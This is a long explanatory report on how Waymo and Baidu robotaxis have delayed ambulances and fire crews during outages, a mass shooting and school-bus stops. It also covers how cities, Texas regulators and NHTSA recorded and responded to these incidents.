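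Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo avoids fatal crashes about as well as it avoids injury crashes, which nobody has yet shown, it prevented about five of them. It also had about 50 fewer crashes with serious but nonfatal injuries than human drivers would have had. At the Japanese value, 100 obstructed responses would cause 0.05 deaths, so Waymo would have prevented about 100 times as many deaths as it caused by obstruction. At the illustrative value, it would still have prevented more than six times as many.

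However, nobody outside the companies knows whether 100 is the right number. At the illustrative value, about 670 obstructed responses would cancel out five avoided deaths, or one every 400,000 miles. At the Japanese value, about 9,500 would, or one every 28,000 miles. Cruise's rough rate in 2023, one fire department report per 70,000 miles, falls between the two. Over Waymo's mileage, that rate would produce nearly 3,900 reports. If every report involved a three-minute delay to an emergency response, the expected deaths would be about 29 at the illustrative value and two at the Japanese one.

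That last figure is almost certainly far too high. Many of the San Francisco reports did not involve a delayed response, Cruise had many more of them than Waymo, and five points per minute is not a realistic risk for most patients. But the crews missed many incidents, so the reports can't set an upper limit. With the published values for typical patients, the benefit from fewer crashes probably outweighs the harm from delays, and could outweigh it by a wide margin if obstructions are rare. The size of that margin depends mostly on a number that isn't public.

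The two sides of this comparison are also calculated differently. The crash figure subtracts Waymo's crashes from those that human drivers would have had. The delay figure doesn't subtract the delays that human drivers cause, because San Francisco had no matching count of them. The formula also leaves out patients who survive a delay with brain damage.

### Why a death from delay leaves no trace

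Suppose a robotaxi delays an ambulance by three minutes, so it arrives in ten minutes instead of seven, and the patient dies of cardiac arrest at home. The patient's records will list a heart condition as the cause of death, and there will be no crash report. The ten-minute response will look slow but not remarkable.

By the Japanese figures, a three-minute delay lowers a typical patient's chance of survival from about 4% to 3%. Out of 100 such patients, about 97 would die instead of 96, and even a careful doctor who knew about the robotaxi delays could not tell which death they had caused.

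To reliably detect a drop in survival from 4% to 3%, researchers would need more than 5,000 cardiac arrests with a delayed response and a similar number without a delay. If 5% of obstructed responses were for cardiac arrests, they would need over 100,000 obstructed responses to find that many. A city can't wait for the effect to show up in its death records, so it has to count the delays themselves.

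## The San Francisco power outage of December 2025

Most of San Francisco's 2023 reports involved one or two robotaxis at a time. On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars began stopping across the affected area, some in the middle of intersections. Other drivers had to swerve around them.

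Waymo and the city each gave an account of the day in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Waymo filed on 30 January 2026. The city's account followed two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The agency (SFMTA), which runs the city's buses and manages its streets, wrote the comments with the fire, police and emergency management departments.

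| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark. For the next few hours Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble. | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters move it so that other units can get in. | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts sending cars back to its depots because some of its own buildings have lost power. | Waymo |
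| About 5 p.m. | Cars' requests for help rise well above the usual volume, and answers slow down. | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for Seventh and Natoma streets. A disabled Waymo car stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late. | SFMTA |
| 5:32 p.m. | Crews go to a building fire near Grant Avenue. A Waymo car blocks one of the later units. | SFMTA |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and works to park its cars or call them back. | Waymo |
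| 6–8 p.m. | Reports of stopped robotaxis reach their peak. | SFMTA |

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can go, and it stays where it is until someone answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days after the outage, says the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But requests for confirmation spiked, and the backlog left some cars stopped at intersections.

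City dispatchers couldn't get through either. Between about 3 and 8 p.m. they called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. 911 operators handled 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally.

The hotline had failed before. On 8 June 2025, during another citywide emergency activation, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes, and Waymo did not deal with the problem until the mayor sent a text.

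### What the 1,593 stops include

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the CPUC's definition of a stoppage event, an average of about two per car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a later hearing refers to "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalling, but that is the number of stops, not cars.

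Not all of the stops involved dark signals. Waymo did not say how many did, or how many stops its cars make on an ordinary Saturday, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 1,593 stops the outage caused. The CPUC also asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo gave no durations beyond the two-minute minimum.

The city identified 42 separate incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, up from six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the incident records mentioned more than one car. In seven incidents, a stalled Waymo car blocked a bus or other transit vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed 41 minutes.

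There was therefore about one city report for every 38 stops in Waymo's log. The city didn't necessarily miss 97% of the obstructions, since many of those stops presumably bothered nobody and one report could cover several cars. But the ratio suggests that such reports are a poor way to measure a fleet-wide failure, especially when the people who would normally write them have more urgent work.

### Two cars moved, three responses affected

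Waymo told the CPUC that it knew of two cases in which first responders had switched a car out of autonomous mode and moved it. The city listed three incidents in which Waymo cars had hindered the fire department, which also runs ambulances. Both numbers can be right, because the city counted disrupted responses whether or not a responder moved a car.

The substation incident belongs in both counts, since firefighters moved that car themselves. The other two incidents may belong only in the city's count. At 5:28 p.m., the ambulance crew's colleagues asked Waymo to move the car, and at 5:55 they were still asking when its field team would arrive. At the Grant Avenue fire, the city messaged companies at 5:32 and again at 5:37 to avoid the area. A dispatcher phoned Waymo at 5:43 about the car blocking the street and was still on hold ten minutes later. If Waymo's staff eventually moved these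 cars, or the cars drove off, neither incident would add to Waymo's count of two, however long the crews had waited.

A police officer could also have moved a Waymo car that was only blocking ordinary traffic. Waymo would count that case, but it would not be one of the city's three fire department incidents.

The city's filing also reports at least four incidents in which responders documented moving a stalled robotaxi, a figure that is harder to reconcile with Waymo's. Responders may have waved or talked some of the cars out of the way without switching them to manual mode. The two filings also cover slightly different hours, and Waymo limited its answer to cases it was aware of. Neither side has published a list that would let anyone match the cars.

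The 40-minute ambulance delay is far longer than most delays in the 2023 reports. The filing does not record the patient's condition or whether another ambulance arrived first, so the medical harm is unknown.

### Why the cars failed together

A company can run remote assistance with few staff because cars usually need help at different times. Suppose each car in a fleet of 800 has a 1% chance of needing an assistant at any given moment, independently of the others. On average, eight cars need help at once, and the chance that 25 or more do is about one in a million, so 24 assistants would seem to be more than enough.

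Larger fleets also appear to need fewer assistants per car. For similar protection, a fleet of 80 cars would need seven assistants, which is about three and a half times as many staff for ten times as many cars. The saving holds as long as the requests are independent.

A power outage removes that independence. Every car runs the same software, so a dark signal that causes one car to need help is likely to cause others to need it too. If the outage raises each car's chance of needing help from 1% to 10%, an average of 80 cars need an assistant at once, and the 24 assistants can't keep up, even if no car malfunctions.

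At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo attributed the hotline's slow answers to the same surge in requests, according to SFCTA. The outage therefore also weakened the city's main way of getting stalled cars moved.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested another way the delays could compound. He noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require helping particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Helping the third car in a line doesn't help much if the first is still waiting for an assistant. Smith was speculating about Waymo's internal systems, but the company later told the hearing that it had created a way to triage operational problems, which suggests that prioritization was at least part of the problem.

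Smith also questioned whether a car that waits like this should be classified as SAE Level 4, which is for systems that can reach a minimal risk condition without a human's help. He said Level 3, which relies on a human as the fallback, is arguably more accurate if the car pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. He has pushed for four years to set a minimum standard for SAE's minimal risk condition, so that not every stop would qualify.

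### How a queue grows

The request rate is not public, so this example uses invented numbers. Ten assistants each take one minute on average to answer a request, so together they can answer ten a minute.

On a normal day, six requests arrive each minute. If arrivals and answering times vary randomly in the way standard queueing formulas assume, the average wait is about 1.5 seconds. At nine requests a minute, the average wait rises to about 40 seconds, but the queue still clears.

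Then the signals fail and 12 requests arrive each minute. The assistants answer ten, so the queue grows by two cars every minute:

| Minutes since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for the next car to ask |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 2 minutes |
| 30 | 60 | 6 minutes |
| 60 | 120 | 12 minutes |

After ten minutes, every new request leads to a stop long enough that a company reports it individually to the CPUC. Demand is only 20% above capacity, but the wait keeps growing as long as the surge lasts.

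If requests fall back to six a minute after an hour, the queue shrinks by four cars a minute and clears in another half hour. This may help explain why reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended rides. The cars still on the road also had to get past the dark signals to reach a depot or a parking space.

The example leaves out two opposing effects. A stuck car sends fewer requests because it doesn't reach the next dark signal, but it may block other cars, which then send requests of their own.

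A company can shorten the queue by hiring more assistants or by having its cars send fewer requests. Cutting requests from 12 a minute to nine would bring the average wait back to 40 seconds with the same ten assistants. Waymo mostly chose to reduce requests.

Waymo's published staffing figures can't replace the invented ones. If all of the about 70 agents on shift worldwide had been free to help San Francisco, there would have been one for every 12 cars in the outage area. Whether that would have been enough depends on how long an answer takes and how often the cars request help. Waymo would not give those figures to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

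### Why an average hides the day

Waymo said its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week in February 2026. At that pace they would cover about 52 million miles in three months, so the 1,593 stops come to about 31 per million miles. A fleet that made 17 or 18 such stops a day, spread across several cities, would have the same quarterly rate but would probably never keep a dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes.

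Over a quarter, the three disrupted fire department responses would be rare, at one per 17 million miles, but all three happened within about three and a half hours in one city.

Average waiting time has the same weakness. The surge in the queueing example causes 90 hours of waiting in total. This adds only about 0.4 seconds to the average over three months of requests at six a minute, so a manager watching that average could easily miss the worst hour of the quarter.

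The largest number of cars stopped at once in one city would show the problem directly. In the example it is 120, while a fleet with the same number of stops spread over three months might never have more than two or three cars stopped at once. The longest wait would show the worst delay anyone faced, though one car with a dead battery could cause a long wait on an otherwise normal day. The number of traffic lanes blocked, and for how many minutes, would distinguish cars that obstructed the street from cars that had parked sensibly. The longest time a dispatcher spent on hold would also be worth adding, because it partly determined how long a responder was delayed on 20 December.

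Most of this needs no new sensors. CPUC staff could use the stop reports they already receive to calculate how many Waymo cars were stopped at once on 20 December. San Francisco can't do this because Waymo claims confidentiality for the detailed data.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo said it had set up the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It then made two changes to address the backlog. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. An internal alert also goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that the company can react sooner than it did on 20 December, when almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension of rides.

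The company also apologized at the March hearing and said it had increased training for the staff who answer the emergency hotline. Its representatives would not say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, complained that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles" (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

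The changes should help in the next blackout, but they only address dark signals. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks show in San Francisco's Presidio, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and had to be towed. Many people there had lost phone service. Philip Koopman pointed out that a car without a connection can't get help, and that a few dozen assistants can't free 100 cars at once even with a working connection. Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" and referred to "several" affected vehicles.

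Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its San Francisco service on 18 November 2026, after several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams.

San Francisco's officials had asked regulators to go beyond a software fix and require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, along with joint exercises to test them. They worried most about a larger fleet in a larger disaster, such as an earthquake that starts fires and closes roads.

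The city acknowledged that its own records could establish little. Dispatchers, firefighters and bus controllers keep records to run their services, and on 20 December they put running those services ahead of recording what happened. Controllers verbally reported more blocked transit vehicles than anyone wrote down. The city also could not reliably separate delays caused by stalled robotaxis from delays caused by the outage itself. Without the times and locations in Waymo's data, it couldn't check how many cars had stopped near fire stations or on transit routes, or for how long.

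### The stall in Wuhan

The best-documented comparable case is from Wuhan, China, where Baidu runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police began receiving reports of its cars stopped in the road. A traffic officer said at least 100 had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some were in fast lanes or on elevated expressways. TechNode (2026) reported several rear-end collisions but no injuries, and said some passengers waited nearly two hours.

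*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that one passenger's car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. The doors opened, but he told Wang he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that another passenger called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. As in San Francisco, help became hard to reach when many people needed it.

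The stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan probably had different causes. In San Francisco the trouble began outside the company, and more than 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In Wuhan the police suspected a system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the link between the cars and Baidu's central systems was more likely to have failed than the driving software. If so, extra assistants would have helped little, because they could not have connected to the cars. The cars would have needed a way to leave the traffic lane without a connection.

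The Wuhan stall might look worse in crash statistics because of the rear-end collisions, but they would still leave out the passengers stranded on the expressway and most of the blocked traffic.

Chinese authorities reacted much more strongly than California's. They suspended new permits for Level 4 vehicles nationwide, which stopped companies from expanding or starting new tests, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that permits had resumed by late July. Waymo restarted most of its San Francisco service the day after the blackout, but Apollo Go stayed off Wuhan's streets for about four months and returned in August only to some outlying districts.

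The longer suspension did not lead to a fuller public explanation. Wuhan's transport bureau had promised in April to publish the results of its investigation. By early September, Baidu had still not disclosed what caused the failure or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

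## Austin: the 2026 shooting scene and the city's incident log

Austin has kept a log of robotaxi incidents since 2023, although Texas law bars cities from regulating the cars. In the city's best-known incident, early on Sunday, 1 March 2026, a Waymo car stopped in front of an ambulance heading to Buford's, a bar on West Sixth Street where a gunman had opened fire. A bystander filmed the incident. The shooting killed four people, including the gunman, and injured 15.

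### The night of the shooting

The fullest public account comes from a city hearing on 29 April, which The Austin Chronicle covered. The first 911 call came in at 1:58 a.m. Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026) reports that police chief Lisa Davis told the hearing officers and paramedics responded within 57 seconds. About eight minutes after the call, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance that was still on its way, so the ambulance had to take another route.

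Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) reported that the car was on its way to pick up a rider nearby. In the video, it inches forward as a police cruiser pulls up behind it, and an officer gets out and talks to Waymo through the car's speaker. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the officer drove the car into a parking garage within a minute and a half of arriving.

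Estimates of how long the car blocked the street range from about a minute to "a few minutes". The shorter estimates come from a bystander's video, which doesn't show how long the car had been there before filming began, and the longer one comes from the police at the hearing. These estimates don't measure the ambulance's delay, which was the time it spent waiting plus the time added by the detour. Press accounts of the hearing don't give that figure.

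Captain Christa Stedman, a spokesperson for Austin-Travis County Emergency Medical Services (EMS), acknowledged that the car "did briefly interfere with access for one ambulance". She said there was no "significant impact to patient care or overall response operations". This is plausible, since other crews had arrived within about a minute. But her assessment covers the response as a whole and doesn't rule out a small effect on the patient that ambulance would have reached first.

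The hearing also revealed a second obstruction, which early reports by Axios and the Tribune did not mention. Minutes after the first one, firefighters had set up an ambulance corridor between Sixth and Seventh streets. They found four or five Waymo cars lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances backing up behind them. Firefighters and police officers tried for several minutes to wave the cars south as the traffic light cycled several times. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance staff.

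This may have been the more serious of the two obstructions. It held up more than one ambulance and occupied several people who had other work to do. In the Chronicle's account, the officials' assurance about patient care applied to the Nueces Street blockage, not to this one.

Austin's dispatch software automatically emails robotaxi companies about emergencies, and the city expects them to keep their cars at least 1,000 feet away for an hour, according to the city presentation *Autonomous Vehicle Update* (Bray, 2025). On 1 March the exclusion zone was slow to appear, and EMS commander Roger Patterson said it was "significantly smaller" than expected. A full-sized zone in place within eight minutes might have prevented both obstructions, though any cars already inside would still have needed a way out. California now legally requires companies to act on such a message within two minutes,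 while Austin can only request that they comply.

Waymo gave most of its account in private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company would not attend the hearing. Waymo said it had already given city and state officials a "detailed and confidential overview of the event", including planned improvements to its emergency procedures. Outsiders therefore can't check why the car stopped. It was creeping forward in the video, so it may have been trying to continue its trip, though Tandon and colleagues treat the incident as a fallback stop and attribute it to perception and planning.

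### How the city keeps its log

Austin's fire crews complained about driverless cars well before Waymo offered rides there. In August 2023 a lieutenant at a station near the University of Texas wrote to colleagues that the cars were causing problems for crews trying to leave the station, according to Axios' *Austin emergency officials grapple with autonomous vehicles* (2023). That year the city began tracking incidents and set up an AV Safety Working Group of first responders and city officials, Daily Dispatch reported. The group trains crews, communicates with AV companies and standardizes how departments document incidents.

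City transportation staff compile the log from other departments' reports and from calls to 311, the city's non-emergency line. They update a public dashboard every week. City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* states that staff do not validate the reports and that they leave out incidents that people have only posted about on social media. For the incident in the Facebook video of the Waymo car to enter the log, someone had to report it to the city.

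Austin's incident log covers collisions, near misses, blocked traffic, cars that ignored a police officer's directions, and other safety concerns. The near-miss entries include two events, on 20 and 24 September 2023, in which driverless cars hindered fire engines. A count of only the blocked-traffic entries would leave these out.

| Period | Entries | Known breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July to 24 October 2023 | 52 | – |
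| July 2023 to 10 December 2024 | 73 | 53 about Cruise; 31 from fire and police officials; nearly 30% near misses |
| 2023 to early March 2026 | 230 | – |
| 2023 to late April 2026 | 248 | – |

Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024) provides the breakdown for 2024. If all four totals count the same things, the log gained 52 entries in its first 15 weeks and 21 in the next 13 months, after Cruise had stopped its driverless service. It then gained 157 in 15 months as Waymo and others expanded.

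Cruise was shutting down by the end of 2024, so about 195 of the 248 entries must concern other companies or unidentified cars. Waymo probably accounts for many of them because it has the largest fleet. But Tesla, Avride, Zoox and Volkswagen were also running cars in Austin by August 2025, and the total doesn't show how many entries each company had. The Dallas Observer (2026) counted 31 entries for 2026 by about May, two of them about school buses.

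### What the log adds, and what it misses

The city's log missed most of the 2024 crashes involving self-driving cars. It has two collisions for that year, while the Tribune counted just under two dozen in federal crash data for Austin. But the log includes blocked fire stations and ignored police signals, which the federal data leave out.

Battalion Chief Matt Holmes told the hearing that in October 2025 a Waymo car entered a fire scene, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with pressurized water. Without damage to the car or the hose, Waymo did not have to report this to NHTSA, and Texas has no equivalent of California's reports on stopped cars, so the public record of the incident depends on the fire crew.

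Waymo presumably has much better records of these incidents. Shweta Shrivastava, a senior director at the company, told Axios (*Texas Testbed*, 2026) that its internal systems catch problems well before anyone reports them. If that is right, Waymo could fill many of the log's gaps, but it would also be choosing which of its own failures to count. The city's log is useful partly because its complaints come from people who don't run the cars.

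The log also takes staff time. When the city launched its dashboard, some officials objected that public employees would be doing the companies' work, according to KVUE. Checking every report would take even more time. Without checks, the log could list the same car twice if an officer reported it and a resident called 311, or list five cars stuck at one intersection as a single entry.

Publicity could also increase complaints without any change in the cars, but the log shows no clear jump after the shooting. It grew by about 2.4 entries a week from December 2024 to early March 2026, and by about 2.5 a week over the following seven weeks. The Dallas Observer's count suggests that early 2026 had been quieter, with perhaps 13 entries before 9 March and 18 afterward. The video might explain the increase, but with numbers this small it could easily be chance.

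The log's most serious weakness is that it doesn't record how much the cars drove. According to Axios, Waymo had 300 cars in Austin by April 2026, and they had driven 10.7 million miles there without a driver. If every entry not about Cruise involved Waymo, that would be about one entry per 55,000 miles. Some of those entries involve other companies, so the number of logged Waymo incidents is lower, but the number of actual incidents is probably higher than the number logged. The rate also can't be compared with Cruise's in San Francisco, because Austin's log includes complaints from residents, while Cruise's rate counted only fire department reports.

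City staff use the log to pass reports to the companies, look for places where problems recur, and share data with state and federal agencies. They can use an unvalidated list to identify a fire station that robotaxis keep blocking, but not to decide whether Waymo is worse than Tesla.

### The Texas rules of 2026

Texas has barred cities from regulating autonomous vehicles since 2017. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, requires a company to get state authorization before it carries passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) began enforcing this requirement on 28 May 2026.

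A company can get authorization by submitting written statements, without passing a test. It must acknowledge, among other things, that its cars can obey traffic laws and reach a minimal risk condition after a failure. TxDMV must approve any application that meets the requirements. The law defines a minimal risk condition much as SAE does, so a car that stops in front of an ambulance can still meet the definition.

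The company must also give the Texas Department of Public Safety a plan for emergency crews that covers how to reach the company's support staff, how to remove or tow a car, and how to recognize whether the ADS is engaged. This should help a crew that finds a stalled car in its way, but the law sets no time limit for answering the crew's call and does not require companies to keep their cars out of an emergency area.

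Neither the law's provisions on automated vehicles nor TxDMV's rules require a company to report an obstruction without a crash. The law imposes duties after an incident only if there was a collision. While TxDMV was writing its rules, Austin asked what data companies would have to give cities, including data on "emergency response interactions". It also wanted companies to provide a 24-hour emergency contact for setting up exclusion zones. TxDMV replied in *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) that both requests were outside its authority. It also said the law did not allow it to require a company's crash history, which Dallas had wanted.

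TxDMV can restrict or suspend an authorization if a car is not in safe operational condition and endangers the public. Under the law, a car endangers the public if its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. Anyone can file a complaint, but according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the department is "unlikely" to act on cases that don't meet that standard.

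Even when a case meets the standard, the process is slow:

1. TxDMV notifies the company and gives it a reasonable period to fix the problem.
2. If the company does not certify a fix, TxDMV issues a decision, and the company has ten days to request a review.
3. The suspension or restriction takes effect when the decision becomes final.
4. The company can then ask for a hearing. If the hearing does not take place within 60 days of the final decision, the company automatically gets its authorization back.

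TxDMV can suspend a company immediately for failing to update its paperwork, but not for running a dangerous car. The department says it can demand updated documents within five days when it suspects a safety problem, which gives it some leverage. It also reads the law as letting it regulate individual vehicles rather than a fleet, which is poorly suited to cases where four or five cars running the same software get stuck at the same corner.

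The Nueces Street blockage would probably not meet the injury standard, because EMS reported no significant effect on patients. A lawyer could argue that blocking ambulances at a mass shooting is likely to cause serious injury, even if it didn't this time. That argument is much harder to make for ordinary calls, because even in cardiac arrest a few minutes' delay lowers a typical patient's chance of survival only slightly. A fleet could cause hundreds of such delays, and probably some deaths, without any single delay meeting the standard.

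### How much the video changed

The shooting can't have led to the Texas robotaxi rules, though the headline of EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) makes it sound as if blocked ambulances did. The legislature passed the law in 2025, and TxDMV's rules took effect on 27 February 2026, two days before the shooting. Earlier incidents may have influenced the legislature.

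The city responded faster to the video. On 11 March, five council members wrote to Waymo about it and invited the company to a public meeting (Qadri, 2026, *April 29 Special Called Joint Committee Meeting on Autonomous Vehicles*). Waymo briefed officials privately and promised changes. The April hearing covered both the shooting and earlier incidents, and council member Zo Qadri argued there that the case was "not a one-off incident". The log helped support his argument, because a single video can't show whether a problem is common.

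But the council has no power over Waymo's authorization. It could only lobby for changes to the law, and the City of Austin's *April 29, 2026 Public Safety Committee Special Called Meeting* (2026) lists amendments to the city's legislative agenda as an item for possible action.

There is less sign that the video influenced state or federal regulators. In its July letter, NHTSA cited multiple documented instances over several months, so accumulated cases seem to have mattered more to the agency than any one recording. A Texas Senate committee took up driverless cars on 25 August, but the effect it planned to study was on traffic collisions, according to Texas Policy Research's *Texas Senate* (2026).

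The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, told that committee it was too early to judge the new program. Its *Texas should collect more data before evaluating its autonomous vehicle program* (2026) called TxDMV's reviews of complaints "crucial" for future evaluations. These complaints allege that a car caused, or was likely to cause, serious injury or death. If Texas judges the program mainly on them, it will not count most blocked ambulances.

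## School buses, police signals and federal recalls

Austin's school district had better evidence about robotaxis than the city's log provided, because its buses carry cameras. They film any car that passes while a bus has extended its stop arm, the folding stop sign that requires traffic to wait while children get on or off, so the evidence doesn't depend on someone noticing the car and finding time to write a report. Good Morning America reported that the district had found at least 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the school year began in August 2025. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

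Waymo reported no collisions in these incidents, so the federal crash-reporting order did not cover them. NHTSA instead examined them under its power to investigate safety defects. By late November 2026, Waymo had recalled its software over how it handled school buses, flooded roads, closed freeway lanes and police hand signals.

### One incident in Atlanta

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street toward the right side of a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opened an investigation on 17 October. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the opening document, lists no manufacturer reports, no crashes, and a single entry under "Other", a media report about the Atlanta bus, as the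 basis for the decision.

Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before. That inference is reasonable because the cars share software, although a single incident would normally be weak evidence of a defect.

Waymo already had more evidence, which it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a company describes a defect and its remedy. Its own monitoring had found a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, also on 22 September, and drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. This may have been a different car from the one in Atlanta, which stopped before driving on. By October, Waymo's engineers were analyzing a rise in such events. The crash order did not require the company to tell NHTSA about any of them.

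The engineers traced the fault to a feature meant to keep the cars from getting in the way of buses and other "priority vehicles". A software release in August had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the road. A feature intended to prevent one non-collision harm had therefore caused another. A company that counted only blocked buses might have recorded this as an improvement.

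### From investigation to recall

The school bus case went through these steps:

1. **A lead.** NHTSA learned of an incident, in this case from the media.
2. **A preliminary evaluation.** The agency opened an investigation to find out how widespread the behavior was.
3. **An information request.** It demanded records from the company.
4. **A recall.** Waymo filed a report on the defect. Since it owns all the cars and can update them remotely, no car had to go back to a dealer.
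5. **A recall query.** NHTSA later began to examine whether the remedy had worked.

Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were traveling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email sent on 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would comply, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall. Eight days later, Waymo decided to recall 3,067 vehicles.

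Waymo had already updated every car between 5 and 17 November. The recall put the company's explanation of the fault on the public record but did not change how the cars drove. When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, cited "12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians" than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That comparison is relevant to children's safety, but it does not measure how often the cars stay stopped for a bus.

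Once an investigation is open, NHTSA can demand detailed information. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, covered every alleged passing of a stopped school bus that Waymo knew of. The agency asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, how Waymo first learned of each incident, and what part remote assistance had played. For incidents outside the crash order, it demanded video from 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after the possible violation. A company that doesn't answer risks the same daily penalties as under the crash order, up to about $139 million.

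San Francisco never got comparable answers about blocked fire engines. Its fire department lacked the total number of encounters, which it needed to calculate how often robotaxis blocked its engines. Waymo's answer about how it learned of each incident would show which ones its monitoring had missed.

But the investigation has to start first, and that depends on somebody bringing an incident to NHTSA's attention. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required crash report five days later. In the Atlanta case, the investigation began 25 days after the incident, and it might have begun much later without the media report.

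NHTSA also has to connect the behavior to vehicle safety, which in these cases has meant the risk of a crash. In its information request, the agency justified the school bus investigation by saying that the behavior "may increase the risk of crash, injury, and property damage". Waymo described the danger in its recall report as an increased risk of collision. Crash risk is easy to argue when children are crossing the road, but harder when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, because the delay, not the car, endangers the patient. NHTSA might be able to argue that a delay makes an injury worse, but Waymo's recalls over school buses, flooded roads and construction zones did not depend on that argument.

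### Incidents after the fix

The district's cameras kept running after Waymo updated its cars, and Futurism's *Straight Bussin* reported at least one more violation in Austin by early December. The best-documented later case is from 12 January 2026, when an empty Waymo car passed a bus picking up students on East Oltorf Street. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

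The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, but the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on.

This failure differed from the one in the recall report. In the earlier cases, the software determined without help that the car was in the way, but on East Oltorf Street it requested help and received the wrong answer. Waymo could have tested its repair thoroughly, found that the original fault was gone, and still had cars passing school buses. The cameras could detect this because they record whether a car passes the bus, whatever the reason.

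Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which shows why Waymo had looked at how often human drivers pass stopped school buses before it decided on a recall. Bus cameras film both human drivers and robotaxis, so a school district could count violations by both in the same way. San Francisco's fire department could not do that with its forms. A fair comparison would still need the number of stopped buses that each group encountered.

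On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened its recall query, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo said the fix was complete. The agency withheld the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). A recall query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it isn't a finding that the remedy failed.

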